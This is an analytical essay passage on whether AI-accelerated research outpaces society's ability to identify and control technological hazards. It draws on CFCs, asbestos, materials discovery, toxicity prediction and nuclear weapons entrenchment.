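Economists make a related argument about work inside the laboratory. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, warn that gains in some tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the speed-up of the whole job is

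1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If AI speeds up 60% of a job by a factor of 10, the whole job goes about 2.2 times faster. Even if that 60% took no time at all, the job would go only 2.5 times faster, because the other 40% would take as long as before.

Researchers in biology, chemistry and materials science spend roughly 40% of their time on physical work, according to Radar Digital's report on the Anthropic study. In Anthropic's economic model, which adds assumptions about costs, scientific output in these fields rises three- to fourfold if AI takes over every non-physical task, while output in computing, mathematics and statistics rises 15- or 16-fold. With the AI of 2026 in general use, output rises only 2.02-fold in statistics, 1.96-fold in computing and 1.41-fold in chemistry. These increases are all model estimates, and none has been observed.

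Running studies in parallel can increase the number of new substances each year without shortening the time it takes to learn what any one of them does. A laboratory with enough money can run a hundred two-year studies at once, but each one still takes two years.

### Mathematics and theoretical physics

The results of 2026 support MacAskill and Moorhouse on which fields would speed up first. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago, even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI started solving the Clay Millennium Problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI had started solving them by September 2026. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, mentions AI proofs of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis and of problems of similar stature.

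In theoretical physics, Matt von Hippel, a physicist turned science writer, challenged AI to do a huge calculation that he knew to be hard because he had tried similar work himself. He chose a calculation over a proof because nobody can tell how hard an idea is to find until somebody has found it. The task was to work out how particles scatter in a simplified theory, to a very high level of precision known as nine loops. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) reports that Claude met the challenge within a month.

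These advances are much larger than saving a few hours a week, but they do not yield a speed-up factor, because nobody knows when people would have found the same proofs without AI. They also do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose main claim is about how a new capability comes into everyday use. That process barely applies to a proof, which is finished once mathematicians have checked it against formal rules. Hall notes that a prediction about what a protein does, however, still requires someone to make the protein and test it in a living system.

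Even in theoretical work, people still do some of the choosing of which questions to pursue. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a toolkit for exact calculations that Schwartz built with Claude. Claude found connections between these calculations and problems in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of the connections were correct but unremarkable until Schwartz brought in experts who knew which questions mattered in their fields. Braverman wants mathematicians to keep deciding for themselves which mathematics is worth doing.

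### What scientists report

In everyday research, the measured gains are modest. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combined about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. For a 40-hour week, that is a speed-up of about 1.2 times, since 40 hours' work takes 33.

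The true average may be lower. Hall points out that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. Nearly half of them used AI every day. In a poll by the journal *Nature*, only 25% did, and 34% never used it for research, according to BizPac Review (2026). Checking the AI's output also takes up some of the saved time. Codreanu told Hall that it takes up more than a quarter for 46% of those who save time. But a count of hours saved leaves out any work that a scientist could not have done without AI.

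The speed-up of 1.2 measures something different from the speed-up of 2.5 at which control failed in the coating example. The scientists reported on their own working time, while the example was about how fast people discover a harm and come to depend on the product.

The survey's findings about bottlenecks are more relevant to control. About 44% of the scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, to stages such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats the validation of AI-generated ideas as the most urgent question for science funders.

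Such a backlog of untested ideas can make people safer by delaying new technologies, but it can also delay warnings about the dangers of products already on sale.

Anthropic classified 207,049 research sessions with Claude from August and September 2026. Gathering data takes up 28.6% of research time but accounted for only about 12% of the sessions, and scientists hardly used Claude for physical tasks, according to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). An AI model did the classifying, and it picked the right task 69% of the time in tests with known answers. Liao and colleagues studied over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use.

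Expectations are well above these measurements. In OpenAI's survey, 97.6% of respondents expected AI to bring an important discovery in their field sooner. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) cautions that only 250 people answered, and that the question was hypothetical and concerned a discovery ten years away.

AI may also be changing which subjects scientists choose. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to identify research that relied on AI, and found that AI tools increased the impact of individual scientists but narrowed the focus of science as a whole. According to Physics World, the tools seem to draw research towards areas already rich in data. If so, research into unfamiliar hazards may gain least, because there is little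 data about them.

### A faster design and a usable product

Laboratory biology has some of the clearest evidence of faster design. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* describes using Claude to design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target molecule. Designing one is an early step towards a protein-based drug and has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target. Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets, and between 22% and 35% of its individual designs worked. The gain at this step is clearly large, though "weeks or months" is a loose baseline and Anthropic was testing its own models.

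A binder is still a long way from being a medicine. As a made-up example, suppose design takes six months, and safety tests, trials and approval take another eight years. If AI makes design 20 times faster, patients get the medicine after eight years and nine days instead of eight and a half years, so the whole process is only about 6% faster. AI could save more time if its designs failed less often in trials, because developers would have to start again less often.

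Automation could shorten some of the physical steps. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) describes a shared specification that lets AI agents operate microscopes, robotic arms and other instruments. Anthropic says the specification cuts the time needed to connect a laboratory's equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes. But this mostly saves time in setting up a laboratory, and growing cells still takes as long as before. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

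These limits may not last. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave a Claude model a set of tasks with a robot dog. Working alone, the model was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team had been less than a year earlier. The people were not robotics experts, and the researchers stress that AI is far from having solved robotics. But when the human teams did the tasks, the best Claude model available could not do them alone, so measurements of AI's contribution to physical work can go out of date within a year.

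Some delays also exist only because people require them. Drug companies wait for trial results because regulators demand evidence of safety. A government that urgently wants a weapon can cut its tests short, and someone who means to do harm needs no approval. Testing and approval may therefore slow the development of weapons much less than that of medicines.

### Biotechnology, materials and weapons

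Evidence for a speed-up is weaker in materials research than in biology. The three- to fourfold gain for materials science comes from modelling a future in which AI does all the non-physical work. AI can propose candidate materials, and Anthropic has tested Claude on the data that chemists use to check a compound's identity and purity. But chemists still have to make the substance, engineers have to produce it in quantity, and some kinds of wear or harm appear only after years.

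Public evidence that AI speeds up research is scarcest for weapons laboratories. Staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, wrote *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a commentary on how AI can help scientists test hypotheses and design experiments, but it includes no measured speed-up. Secrecy would make one hard to check, because outsiders seldom learn how long a weapons project took or would have taken without AI. By von Hippel's test, weapons designers can probably do their calculations faster, but this doesn't show how fast they can test and produce a weapon.

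| Field | What AI speeds up | What still takes calendar time | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology | Protein design, data analysis | Growing cells, animal studies, human trials | Good for early design, from a company's tests of its own models; weak for finished products |
| Materials | Proposing candidates, interpreting chemical analyses | Synthesis, large-scale production, tests of ageing and long exposure | Weak; the estimates of overall gains come from a model |
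| Weapons | Probably calculation, simulation and control software | Field tests, production, training | Very weak; mostly inference from other fields |

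## Whether hazards can be known in time: new materials and chemicals

The second premise of the argument is that knowledge of hazards does not come early enough to make up for faster research. New materials and chemicals are a good test of this premise because they resemble Collingridge's own cases, in which unintended harm builds up slowly and spreads over many people. People need to know three things about a new substance: whether it does damage by a familiar mechanism, as a solvent might poison the liver; whether it does damage in a way nobody has discovered yet; and how people will use it, since a substance that is safe inside a sealed battery may not be safe in a face cream. Parson expected an undiscovered mechanism to delay control more than a new product would. AI helps much more with familiar mechanisms than with unknown ones.

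### Chlorofluorocarbons from 1928 to 1987

Chemists developed the first commercial chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928, and companies sold them as refrigerants from about 1930. CFCs made refrigerators safer because they did not burn and had low toxicity, while the refrigerants they replaced, such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, were toxic or flammable. Manufacturers later put CFCs in aerosol sprays, insulating foam and cleaning solvents. By the 1960s the American CFC industry was worth $8 billion, according to *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021).

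The warning about CFCs began in the early 1970s, when Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, learned that measurements by the British scientist James Lovelock showed the gases building up in the air. Rowland wondered what would happen to them. In Times Higher Education's *A warm weather warning*, he recalls that CFCs were meant to be inert, but that he and his fellow chemists knew a reaction would come sooner or later.

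Rowland and his colleague Mario Molina worked out the answer. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where intense ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. The chlorine (Cl) then attacks ozone (O₃), the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom to attack another ozone molecule, so a small amount of chlorine can destroy a lot of ozone. Molina and Rowland published their warning in June 1974, 46 years after the first commercial CFCs.

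They called for a ban on CFCs in products such as deodorant and hair spray. Consumers organised boycotts, and Canada, the United States and a few Nordic countries phased out CFC propellants. The University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC’s* dates the American ban to 1978 and a voluntary European agreement to limit production to 1979. These measures were substantial, since sprays had accounted for about 58% of CFC sales in 1976, but most countries did not follow, and growth in other uses offset the cuts.

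Scientists at the time expected no noticeable ozone loss until the middle of the 21st century. In May 1985, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. It was much more severe than anyone had predicted (United Nations Environment Programme, 2019). Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. They started with a modest 50% cut in CFCs and tightened the protocol repeatedly as the science and the substitutes improved. Industrialised countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996.

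The Protocol has phased out almost 99% of the production and use of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because these gases last so long. CFC-12, one of the two main types, has an atmospheric lifetime of 102 years. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic and by 2040 over most of the world. At its worst, the 2025 hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with a 1990–2010 average of 50.1 million (WMO, 2026).

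Even the Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use up in making other chemicals, because its drafters assumed that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that these industrial emissions are now delaying the ozone layer's recovery.

### The window for CFCs, and what AI could have changed

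Counting from 1928, it took 46 years for people to know of the hazard from CFCs, if the 1974 warning counts as knowledge good enough to act on. Industrialised countries took another 22 years to end production, in 1996. Control therefore had to stay feasible for at least 68 years, and it did, although by then a multibillion-dollar industry depended on CFCs. The case contradicts the strict reading of the dilemma of control.

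The margin may have been small, however. Suppose, for illustration, that control would have stopped being feasible in year 100. If CFCs had spread and accumulated *s* times as fast, while knowledge and institutions kept their old pace, that deadline would have moved to year 100/*s*. Control took until year 68, so a speed-up factor of 1.5 would have made it too late. The example shows how a modest speed-up can prevent timely control when discovering a hazard depends on separate advances in measurement and atmospheric chemistry.

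The date also depends on which harm people wanted to prevent. Without the Protocol, ozone would have been badly depleted worldwide by the middle of this century, and governments had decades to stop that. They had much less time to prevent the Antarctic hole. Willi and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the world had started replacing CFCs in 1975, with technology available at about that time and at the pace the Protocol later achieved. The hole would have been smaller and recovery would have come sooner, but even this immediate response to the warning would not have avoided all the damage.

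AI might have shortened the 46 years before the warning. Much of the necessary chemistry was available before 1974, and a system that searched the literature for every possible fate of a long-lived gas could have connected it. But somebody would have had to request that search. If someone in 1928 had asked only whether CFCs were poisonous or flammable, the correct answer would have been that they were much safer than ammonia. A system in 1928 would also have lacked Lovelock's measurements, which later showed that the gases were building up.

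AI could have done less to shorten the eleven years between the warning and the discovery of the hole. Atmospheric models of the period left out the reactions on the surfaces of polar ice clouds that turned out to cause the hole, so running the models faster would not have corrected their forecasts. AI might have helped more with the observations. An American satellite had recorded the very low ozone values over Antarctica, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. A system that checked such anomalies at once could have led to an earlier discovery.

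Finding substitutes for CFCs was a smaller obstacle than it seemed. In January 1988, after a year's research, Bell Laboratories and AT&T announced a cleaning solution that could replace half the use of one CFC solvent within a year. Companies had developed and tested the refrigerant HFC-134a in the 1970s, but nobody produced it commercially until after the Montreal Protocol. Using AI to invent it much earlier would not have helped, because manufacturers had no reason to switch.

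Willi and colleagues do not call the delay unreasonable. The science was disputed, and nobody could estimate the cost of a phase-out without knowing what would replace CFCs. AI could have helped in 1975 by showing governments that replacements were available and roughly what they would cost.

### Harm that takes decades to develop

The delay with CFCs came from the atmosphere and from gaps in chemistry, whereas the delay with asbestos came from how slowly disease develops in the body. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, usually appears 20 to 50 years after a person breathes in the fibres. Industry was using asbestos on a large scale by the late 19th century, but its link to mesothelioma became clear only in 1960, when Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand described 33 cases in South Africa, nearly all in people with probable exposure to asbestos. Many of the patients had lived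 near a mine but never worked in one. Britain did not ban the last types of asbestos until 1999.

As with the coating whose harm took ten years to show, no amount of computing would have made the cancers appear sooner. An AI system with access to every hospital's records might have spotted the first cluster a few years before doctors did, but only after those cancers had appeared.

People knew that asbestos dust was harmful long before they knew it caused mesothelioma. British factory inspectors reported on the damage from 1898, and dust regulations followed in 1931. Inhaled dust was already known to scar the lungs, and acting on that knowledge more firmly would also have prevented many of the later cancers, even though mesothelioma itself was a surprise. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* describes rare cancers and ozone holes as products of ignorance, which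 it distinguishes from scientific uncertainty.

Once scientists understand how a material causes harm, they can look for the same mechanism in other materials. Carbon nanotubes, tiny tubes of carbon used to strengthen plastics, can be long, thin and durable like asbestos fibres. Poland, Duffin and colleagues (2008) injected several kinds into the abdomens of mice and found that, within a week, the long ones caused inflammation and scarring like that from long asbestos fibres. This gave manufacturers and regulators a warning without a 30-year wait, though it did not prove that nanotubes cause cancer in people. AI can extend this search to thousands of materials if someone has already found the mechanism.

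### How AI proposes new materials

The best-known AI project in materials discovery is GNoME, which Google DeepMind published in 2023. It searches for stable crystals, meaning those that would not release energy by breaking down into other known compounds. It swaps some of the elements in known crystals for others and uses a neural network to estimate the energy of each candidate. Researchers then check the most promising candidates with a slower physics calculation and use the results to retrain the network.

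In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) reported 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 381,000 were stable by the updated standard. Other laboratories had already made 736 of the predicted structures independently. As training went on, the share of the network's proposals that passed the physics check rose above 80%.

The same week, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Software trained on published recipes chose ingredients, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and examined the products with X-rays. When a recipe failed, the software proposed another. The team reported that in 17 days the laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds, all supposedly new.

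Other chemists soon re-examined the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The predictions assumed that each element sits in its own fixed place in the crystal. In real samples, similar elements often swap places at random, and about two-thirds of the supposed discoveries were probably known compounds with this disorder. The laboratory's leader, Gerbrand Ceder, replied that its purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

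Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined GNoME's list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Thousands of entries contained scarce radioactive elements that no manufacturer would use. GNoME is still a large and useful list of possible crystals, but most of them are far from being products.

The window for controlling a new material depends more on how long it takes to get from database entry to product than on how many materials the database lists. A predicted crystal harms nobody, and the window starts to close only when someone makes it. Predicted stability is also a poor guide to safety, because GNoME does not calculate how a material dissolves in water or how its dust affects the lungs. For now, the predictions mostly add to the backlog of untested ideas that scientists already report.

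Automated laboratories could work through that backlog. In December 2025 Google DeepMind announced plans to open one for materials research in Britain in 2026. But James Zou told Hall that such laboratories are still mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry. If they become able to make large numbers of new compounds, faster discovery will begin to put pressure on the people who assess those compounds.

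### The backlog of unassessed chemicals

The people who assess chemicals were behind long before AI. Persson, Carney Almroth and colleagues (2022), in *Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities*, cite an estimate of 350,000 chemicals and mixtures on the world market. "Novel entities" are synthetic chemicals, plastics and other things that human activity has introduced into the environment. A planetary boundary is a limit beyond which human pressure may destabilise the natural systems that people depend on. Persson and colleagues could not name a safe total quantity for so many different substances, so they argued that humanity has crossed the boundary because production and releases are growing faster than the world's capacity to assess and monitor them.

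A year later, in *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries*, Richardson, Steffen and colleagues (2023) turned this into a measure, the share of synthetic chemicals that reach the environment without adequate safety testing. They set the limit at zero, which the world clearly exceeds. Both papers show that knowledge is missing, but neither shows how many of the untested chemicals are dangerous. Most may do little harm, but nobody can tell which ones without testing them.

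In the United States, much of the backlog came from the law. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market without new tests. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Environmental Protection Agency had required tests for fewer than 200 of them and had restricted only five existing chemicals under the Act. Until Congress changed the law in 2016, the agency needed evidence of risk before it could demand data, but it often needed the data to show the risk.

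This history weakens one part of the argument that AI will create new substances faster than people can identify their hazards, because human assessors have never kept up. It also shows why computer predictions of toxicity could matter. A credible prediction that a chemical is toxic can give a regulator grounds to demand a laboratory test, and producing predictions for every substance on the market costs almost nothing.

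### Predicting toxicity from structure

Researchers train a toxicity model on chemicals that laboratories have already tested. Software converts each molecule into a list of its structural features, such as rings or chlorine atoms, or into a graph of atoms and bonds. The model learns which features tend to occur with toxic results and estimates the probability that a new molecule is toxic. Chemists did something similar by hand in a method called read-across, inferring the properties of an untested substance from those of the most similar tested substances.

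For familiar kinds of chemicals, software's hazard predictions can be about as consistent as animal tests. Luechtefeld, Marsh and colleagues (2018) trained software on a large database of European safety records. It classified chemicals for nine health hazards with a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on harmful and harmless substances) of 80% to 95%. When laboratories repeated the same animal test on the same chemical, the results matched 78% to 96% of the time. A model trained on animal results also reproduces their errors, and a prediction that agrees with tests on rabbits or rats may still be wrong for people.

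Progress has been slower on a standard test of toxicity models. The Tox21 challenge of 2014 used about 12,000 chemicals and 12 laboratory tests of whether a substance disturbs hormone receptors or triggers a cell's stress responses. The winning system, DeepTox, averaged about 0.85. The score is the probability that a model ranks a random toxic chemical above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. In November 2025, *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery* re-ran old and new methods on the original data. DeepTox and a method from 2017 were still among the best, and the paper concluded that it was unclear whether toxicity prediction had improved substantially in a decade.

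The model is less accurate on chemicals whose structures are unlike those in its training data. Researchers can hide this by accident if they split their data at random, because most test chemicals then closely resemble some in the training set, and the model does well by resemblance alone. Keeping whole families of molecules out of training makes the test harder, and scores usually drop. Resemblance can also mislead, because chemicals with similar structures can differ in toxicity. Methanol and ethanol differ by one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms, but the body turns methanol into formic acid, which can blind or kill.

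New materials make this harder. Most toxicity data concern small organic molecules, while GNoME proposes inorganic crystals. The effects of a nanomaterial can also depend on the size and shape of its particles, so its chemical formula alone is not enough to tell whether it is safe. In the nanotube experiment, long and short tubes of the same element had different effects.

Even an imperfect model can greatly reduce laboratory testing. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 new substances are harmful, and that a model correctly identifies 80% of the harmful ones and 80% of the harmless ones. It flags 400 harmful substances and 1,900 harmless ones. The laboratory then has 2,300 substances to test instead of 10,000, and 17% of them are harmful instead of 5%. But the model misses 100 harmful substances. If manufacturers treat a prediction that a substance is harmless as permission to sell it, those 100 reach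 the market with less scrutiny than before.

Using such a model at the design stage can reveal a familiar hazard before the first demonstration, as in the last row of the coating example. This is the best evidence against the second premise, but it does not extend to hazards with unknown mechanisms. CFCs would have passed screening by a perfect toxicity model, because their effect on the ozone layer is unrelated to toxicity.

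### Predicting how people will use a material

A substance's risk also depends on where it ends up. *The missing link in nanomaterials governance* explains that this is hard to foresee for nanomaterials because their manufacturers mostly sell them to other manufacturers. For example, Saif Haque, a chemist at Imperial College London, studied one form of titanium dioxide to make solar cells. His findings led him to work on light-emitting displays and on chemical sensors for uses such as airport security.

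The chain of users can also be long. A company may sell titanium dioxide particles to a manufacturer that uses them to make self-cleaning tiles. A builder puts the tiles in a house and sells it, and years later the homeowner drills into the bathroom wall. A test of the original powder would not show who breathes the dust from drilling, or how often. AI could trace known supply chains and suggest likely uses, but when the material first appears, people have not yet made many of the decisions that lead to exposure.

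Behavioural scientists can study some of these decisions early. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Iyad Rahwan, Azim Shariff and Jean-François Bonnefon propose running controlled experiments on technologies that do not exist yet. Researchers describe or simulate a future technology, vary its features or the rules around it, and record what participants choose. The simulation may be a written scenario, a mock-up of an app, virtual reality, or a robot that a hidden person operates.

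Their main example is the self-driving car. Starting in 2016, they asked people whom a car should spare when it cannot avoid a crash. As citizens, participants wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but as buyers they preferred cars that protected their passengers. The later Moral Machine experiment collected over 40 million decisions from around the world, and these differed between cultures. The results informed policy recommendations and some legislation before anyone could buy a fully autonomous car.

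Other experiments had people play cooperation games with software agents. Even when the agents were cooperative, participants cooperated less with them than with other people, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine. These studies seemed speculative at the time, but they gave researchers a head start when chatbots and AI agents became common.

Rahwan and colleagues describe serious limits to the method. Participants may misjudge how they would behave, society may change before the technology arrives, and the technology may turn out differently than expected. About twenty years ago, researchers asked people how they felt about using nanotechnology to improve their minds, but nanotechnology did not develop in that direction. Rahwan and colleagues therefore advise researchers to choose technologies that have at least a small working prototype, and effects that are moderate in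 size and appear soon after people start using the technology.

That advice leaves out most of the harms that worried Collingridge. An hour-long experiment can show whether people would buy a spray can, but not what a billion spray cans do over forty years. The three quote the science-fiction writer Frederik Pohl's remark that a good story should predict the traffic jam as well as the car. But a traffic jam is difficult to study under their guidelines, because it depends on years of buying, building and commuting. The prototype rule also gives researchers only the time between the prototype and wide use to run their experiments. If AI shortens that interval, researchers will need faster experiments, and the three suggest that AI bots could sometimes stand in for human participants.

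AI can also forecast events directly. ForecastBench, a test from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. It mainly uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. In October 2025, after an adjustment for difficulty, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute extrapolated that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

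On that trend, AI and the best human forecasters should now be about equal. A forecaster that good that costs almost nothing could help an agency estimate how fast a new coating will sell or whether a rival country will restrict it. But someone has to write the question first, and nobody in 1930 would have thought to ask how likely it was that refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. AI may get better at suggesting such questions, which would reveal more about unfamiliar hazards than further improvement in the Brier score.

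### Can people know a technology's effects from its purposes?

Philosophers disagree about how much anyone can learn about a technology at the start. In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt argue that much research has become "technoscience" since Collingridge's case studies, meaning that even basic research now pursues practical goals. They conclude that assessors can examine those goals while funders are still setting the research agenda.

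Schmidt (2022), in *Technology and the future*, develops the idea into what he calls prospective technology assessment. He thinks that people know, or could know, a lot at the start of research, and that they can in principle identify side effects and risks very early without making firm predictions. They can do this because most new technologies build on or combine existing ones. Assessors of a new reactor design, for example, can draw on what engineers know about previous reactors. He wants scientists and engineers to take part in the assessment because it requires a detailed understanding of the research.

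This works well for familiar mechanisms. Anyone who wants to make long, durable fibres can read about asbestos before starting. It works less well when the harm is unrelated to the purpose. CFCs were meant to cool food safely, and studying that purpose closely would have revealed nothing about ozone. Schmidt's case study of synthetic biology also shows this limit. The field aims to build organisms for technical use, and Schmidt says its central ambition is to use self-organisation. He writes that if engineers achieve this, the risks will be hard to assess.

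The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects to the whole project of trying to control the future. In *A forensics of wishing*, a reply to Liebert and Schmidt, Nordmann (2010) argues that people can act only in the present, and that although their actions produce the future, they cannot design it. In his view, anyone who treats Collingridge's dilemma as a problem awaiting a solution shares the technologists' belief that the future can be designed. He would have assessors study the promises that researchers make now and ask what wishes they contain.

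In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) objects specifically to arguments that start with a possibility and then treat it as a fact that demands a response. For example, it is fair to say that if people could become immortal, we would have to decide who may have the treatment. The argument becomes misleading when the speaker then demands that society prepare for immortality now. Nordmann thinks that ethical concern is scarce, and that people who direct it at far-fetched futures neglect the technologies already changing their lives. He also complains that enthusiasts confuse what the laws of nature permit with what engineers can build. Cheetham and Seshadri made much the same complaint about GNoME's crystals.

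Nordmann does not oppose preparation. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, he points out that firefighters train for a plane crashing into a nuclear power plant without claiming to know it will happen. They know that such accidents occur in the world as it is. He adds that policymakers who were watching for the energy technologies of the future missed the rise of fracking, an old idea.

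The 1974 warning about CFCs passes his test, although scientists expected the damage decades later. The gases were already in the air, and others could check the chemistry behind the predicted reactions. Toxicity prediction also passes, since it describes how an existing or fully specified molecule is likely to behave. Biologists' early warning about mirror life is harder to classify because it applies known biology to organisms that nobody can yet build. His criticism applies most strongly to forecasts of how people will use a new material decades from now.

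But his advice to wait for issues to appear becomes riskier as innovation speeds up. In 2007 one of his examples of the "if and then" habit was the claim that more capable machine intelligence would require changes to criminal law. AI agents now act on people's behalf, and the researchers who had studied cooperation with such agents years earlier were better prepared than those who had waited. Many other speculations of that period came to nothing, so one success does not justify them all. But it suggests that a society should fund some early study of technologies that may never arrive, and fund more when the time between a prototype and wide use is short.

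## Whether a technology can still be changed in time: weapons

The third premise is that people lose the power to change course too soon, and that institutions don't respond fast enough to make up for it. Weapons test this premise well because they nearly remove the information problem. A bomb's designers intend it to kill people, so nobody needs ten years of exposure data to learn that it does. The date *k*, when people know the hazard well enough to act, therefore falls at or before the first demonstration. If governments still fail to control a weapon, either it very quickly became hard to give up or they responded very slowly.

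### What remains unknown about a new weapon

Even a weapon's designers can't be sure how rivals will change their plans in response, whether the weapon will make a crisis harder to calm, or who else will obtain it.

Missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads, known as MIRVs, show how much these effects can matter. The United States first tested them in August 1968, largely to get past the missile defences it expected the Soviet Union to build. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that limited such defences to two sites each, but the United States kept its MIRVs, and the Soviet Union deployed its own in the mid-1970s. One missile could now destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, which gave the side that fired first an advantage. Henry Kissinger, who was national security adviser when the United States deployed its MIRVs, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through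 the implications more carefully in 1969 and 1970.

Some people had thought about the implications of MIRVs. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend the deployment of new strategic weapons. The first MIRVs entered service two months later. As with leaded petrol, a warning came in time, but the people who could have acted on it did not accept it.

Nobody has seen two large forces of autonomous weapons fight each other, so nobody knows whether a mistaken attack by one side would set off a counterattack before an officer could step in. AI can help planners run many more war games, but a rival has good reason to hide how it would respond.

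### Why a weapon becomes hard to give up

Collingridge gave several reasons why a mature technology is hard to change. Genus and Stirling link entrenchment to the power problem, which is that people understand a developed technology better but find it harder to reshape. They list competition, the dogmatism of experts and the drawbacks of large scale as further obstacles. All of these can raise what Collingridge called the control cost, the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that turns out to be mistaken.

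Infrastructure and institutions come to depend on a weapon, much as they do on cars. A navy with missile submarines also has dockyards, communication systems and trained crews that serve no other purpose, and it would have to give up or convert all of them if it gave up the submarines. If AI helps an army adopt a weapon and plan its tactics around it sooner, this dependence also develops sooner. Laboratories can likewise come to depend on a particular AI model if they build their methods around it.

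Collingridge thought competition between firms, countries or blocs does harm when rivals become so sure that one technology will prevail that they compete only to have the best version of it and stop looking for alternatives. AI probably strengthens this effect, since each side has to allow for the chance that the other is about to pull ahead. Los Alamos National Laboratory's agenda for fiscal year 2026 places the modernisation of American strategic forces in a world that has three nuclear peers for the first time, and the same passage describes AI as transforming science and security.

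Long lead times, large units and high capital costs are all features of technologies that come in a few big pieces. Collingridge studied these features in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. If a project takes ten years to build, its planners have no experience of the finished product until year ten, when they have already spent most of the money. Such projects may be cheap to run per unit of output, but a wrong decision to build one is slow and expensive to correct.

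AI is most likely to weaken these three causes, because it speeds up redesign and favours smaller weapons. Suppose a navy spends $3 billion on one ship and another country spends the same on drones, bought in batches of 500. If the ship has a serious flaw, the navy must accept it or pay for a refit. The other country can correct a flaw in the next batch of drones, and loses little if it stops buying them.

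Collingridge blamed experts for some of the rigidity. He thought they tended to be too optimistic and too technical, and to serve the large organisations that paid for their advice. Genus and Stirling add that dogmatism flourishes where outsiders cannot scrutinise decisions, for example because of official secrecy. Weapons programmes are an extreme case, since most possible critics are not allowed to see the evidence. An AI system with access to the files could look for weak assumptions, if its owners wanted it to. But one trained on a laboratory's own reports might repeat the laboratory's assumptions.

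The last cause is the "hedging circle" of energy planning, in which extra supply creates the demand that planners forecast. This continues because planners think a shortage would cost more than a surplus. Saving energy or trying smaller sources seems risky by comparison, so the energy system also becomes less varied.

Arms races can work in a similar way, with a rival in place of the consumer. In the late 1950s American officials feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour and expanded their own programmes. In 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. By then the American build-up was under way, and during the 1960s the Soviet Union built the large force that the Americans had forecast.

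AI could speed up each turn of this circle. Suppose two countries each enlarge their arsenals by 20% in every round of competition. If a round takes five years, the arsenals roughly double in twenty years, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.1. If AI cuts a round to one year, they grow about 38-fold in the same period, provided the countries can afford it. But the missile gap also shows how countries can break out of the circle. Better intelligence gathering ended the fear, and AI can improve that too.

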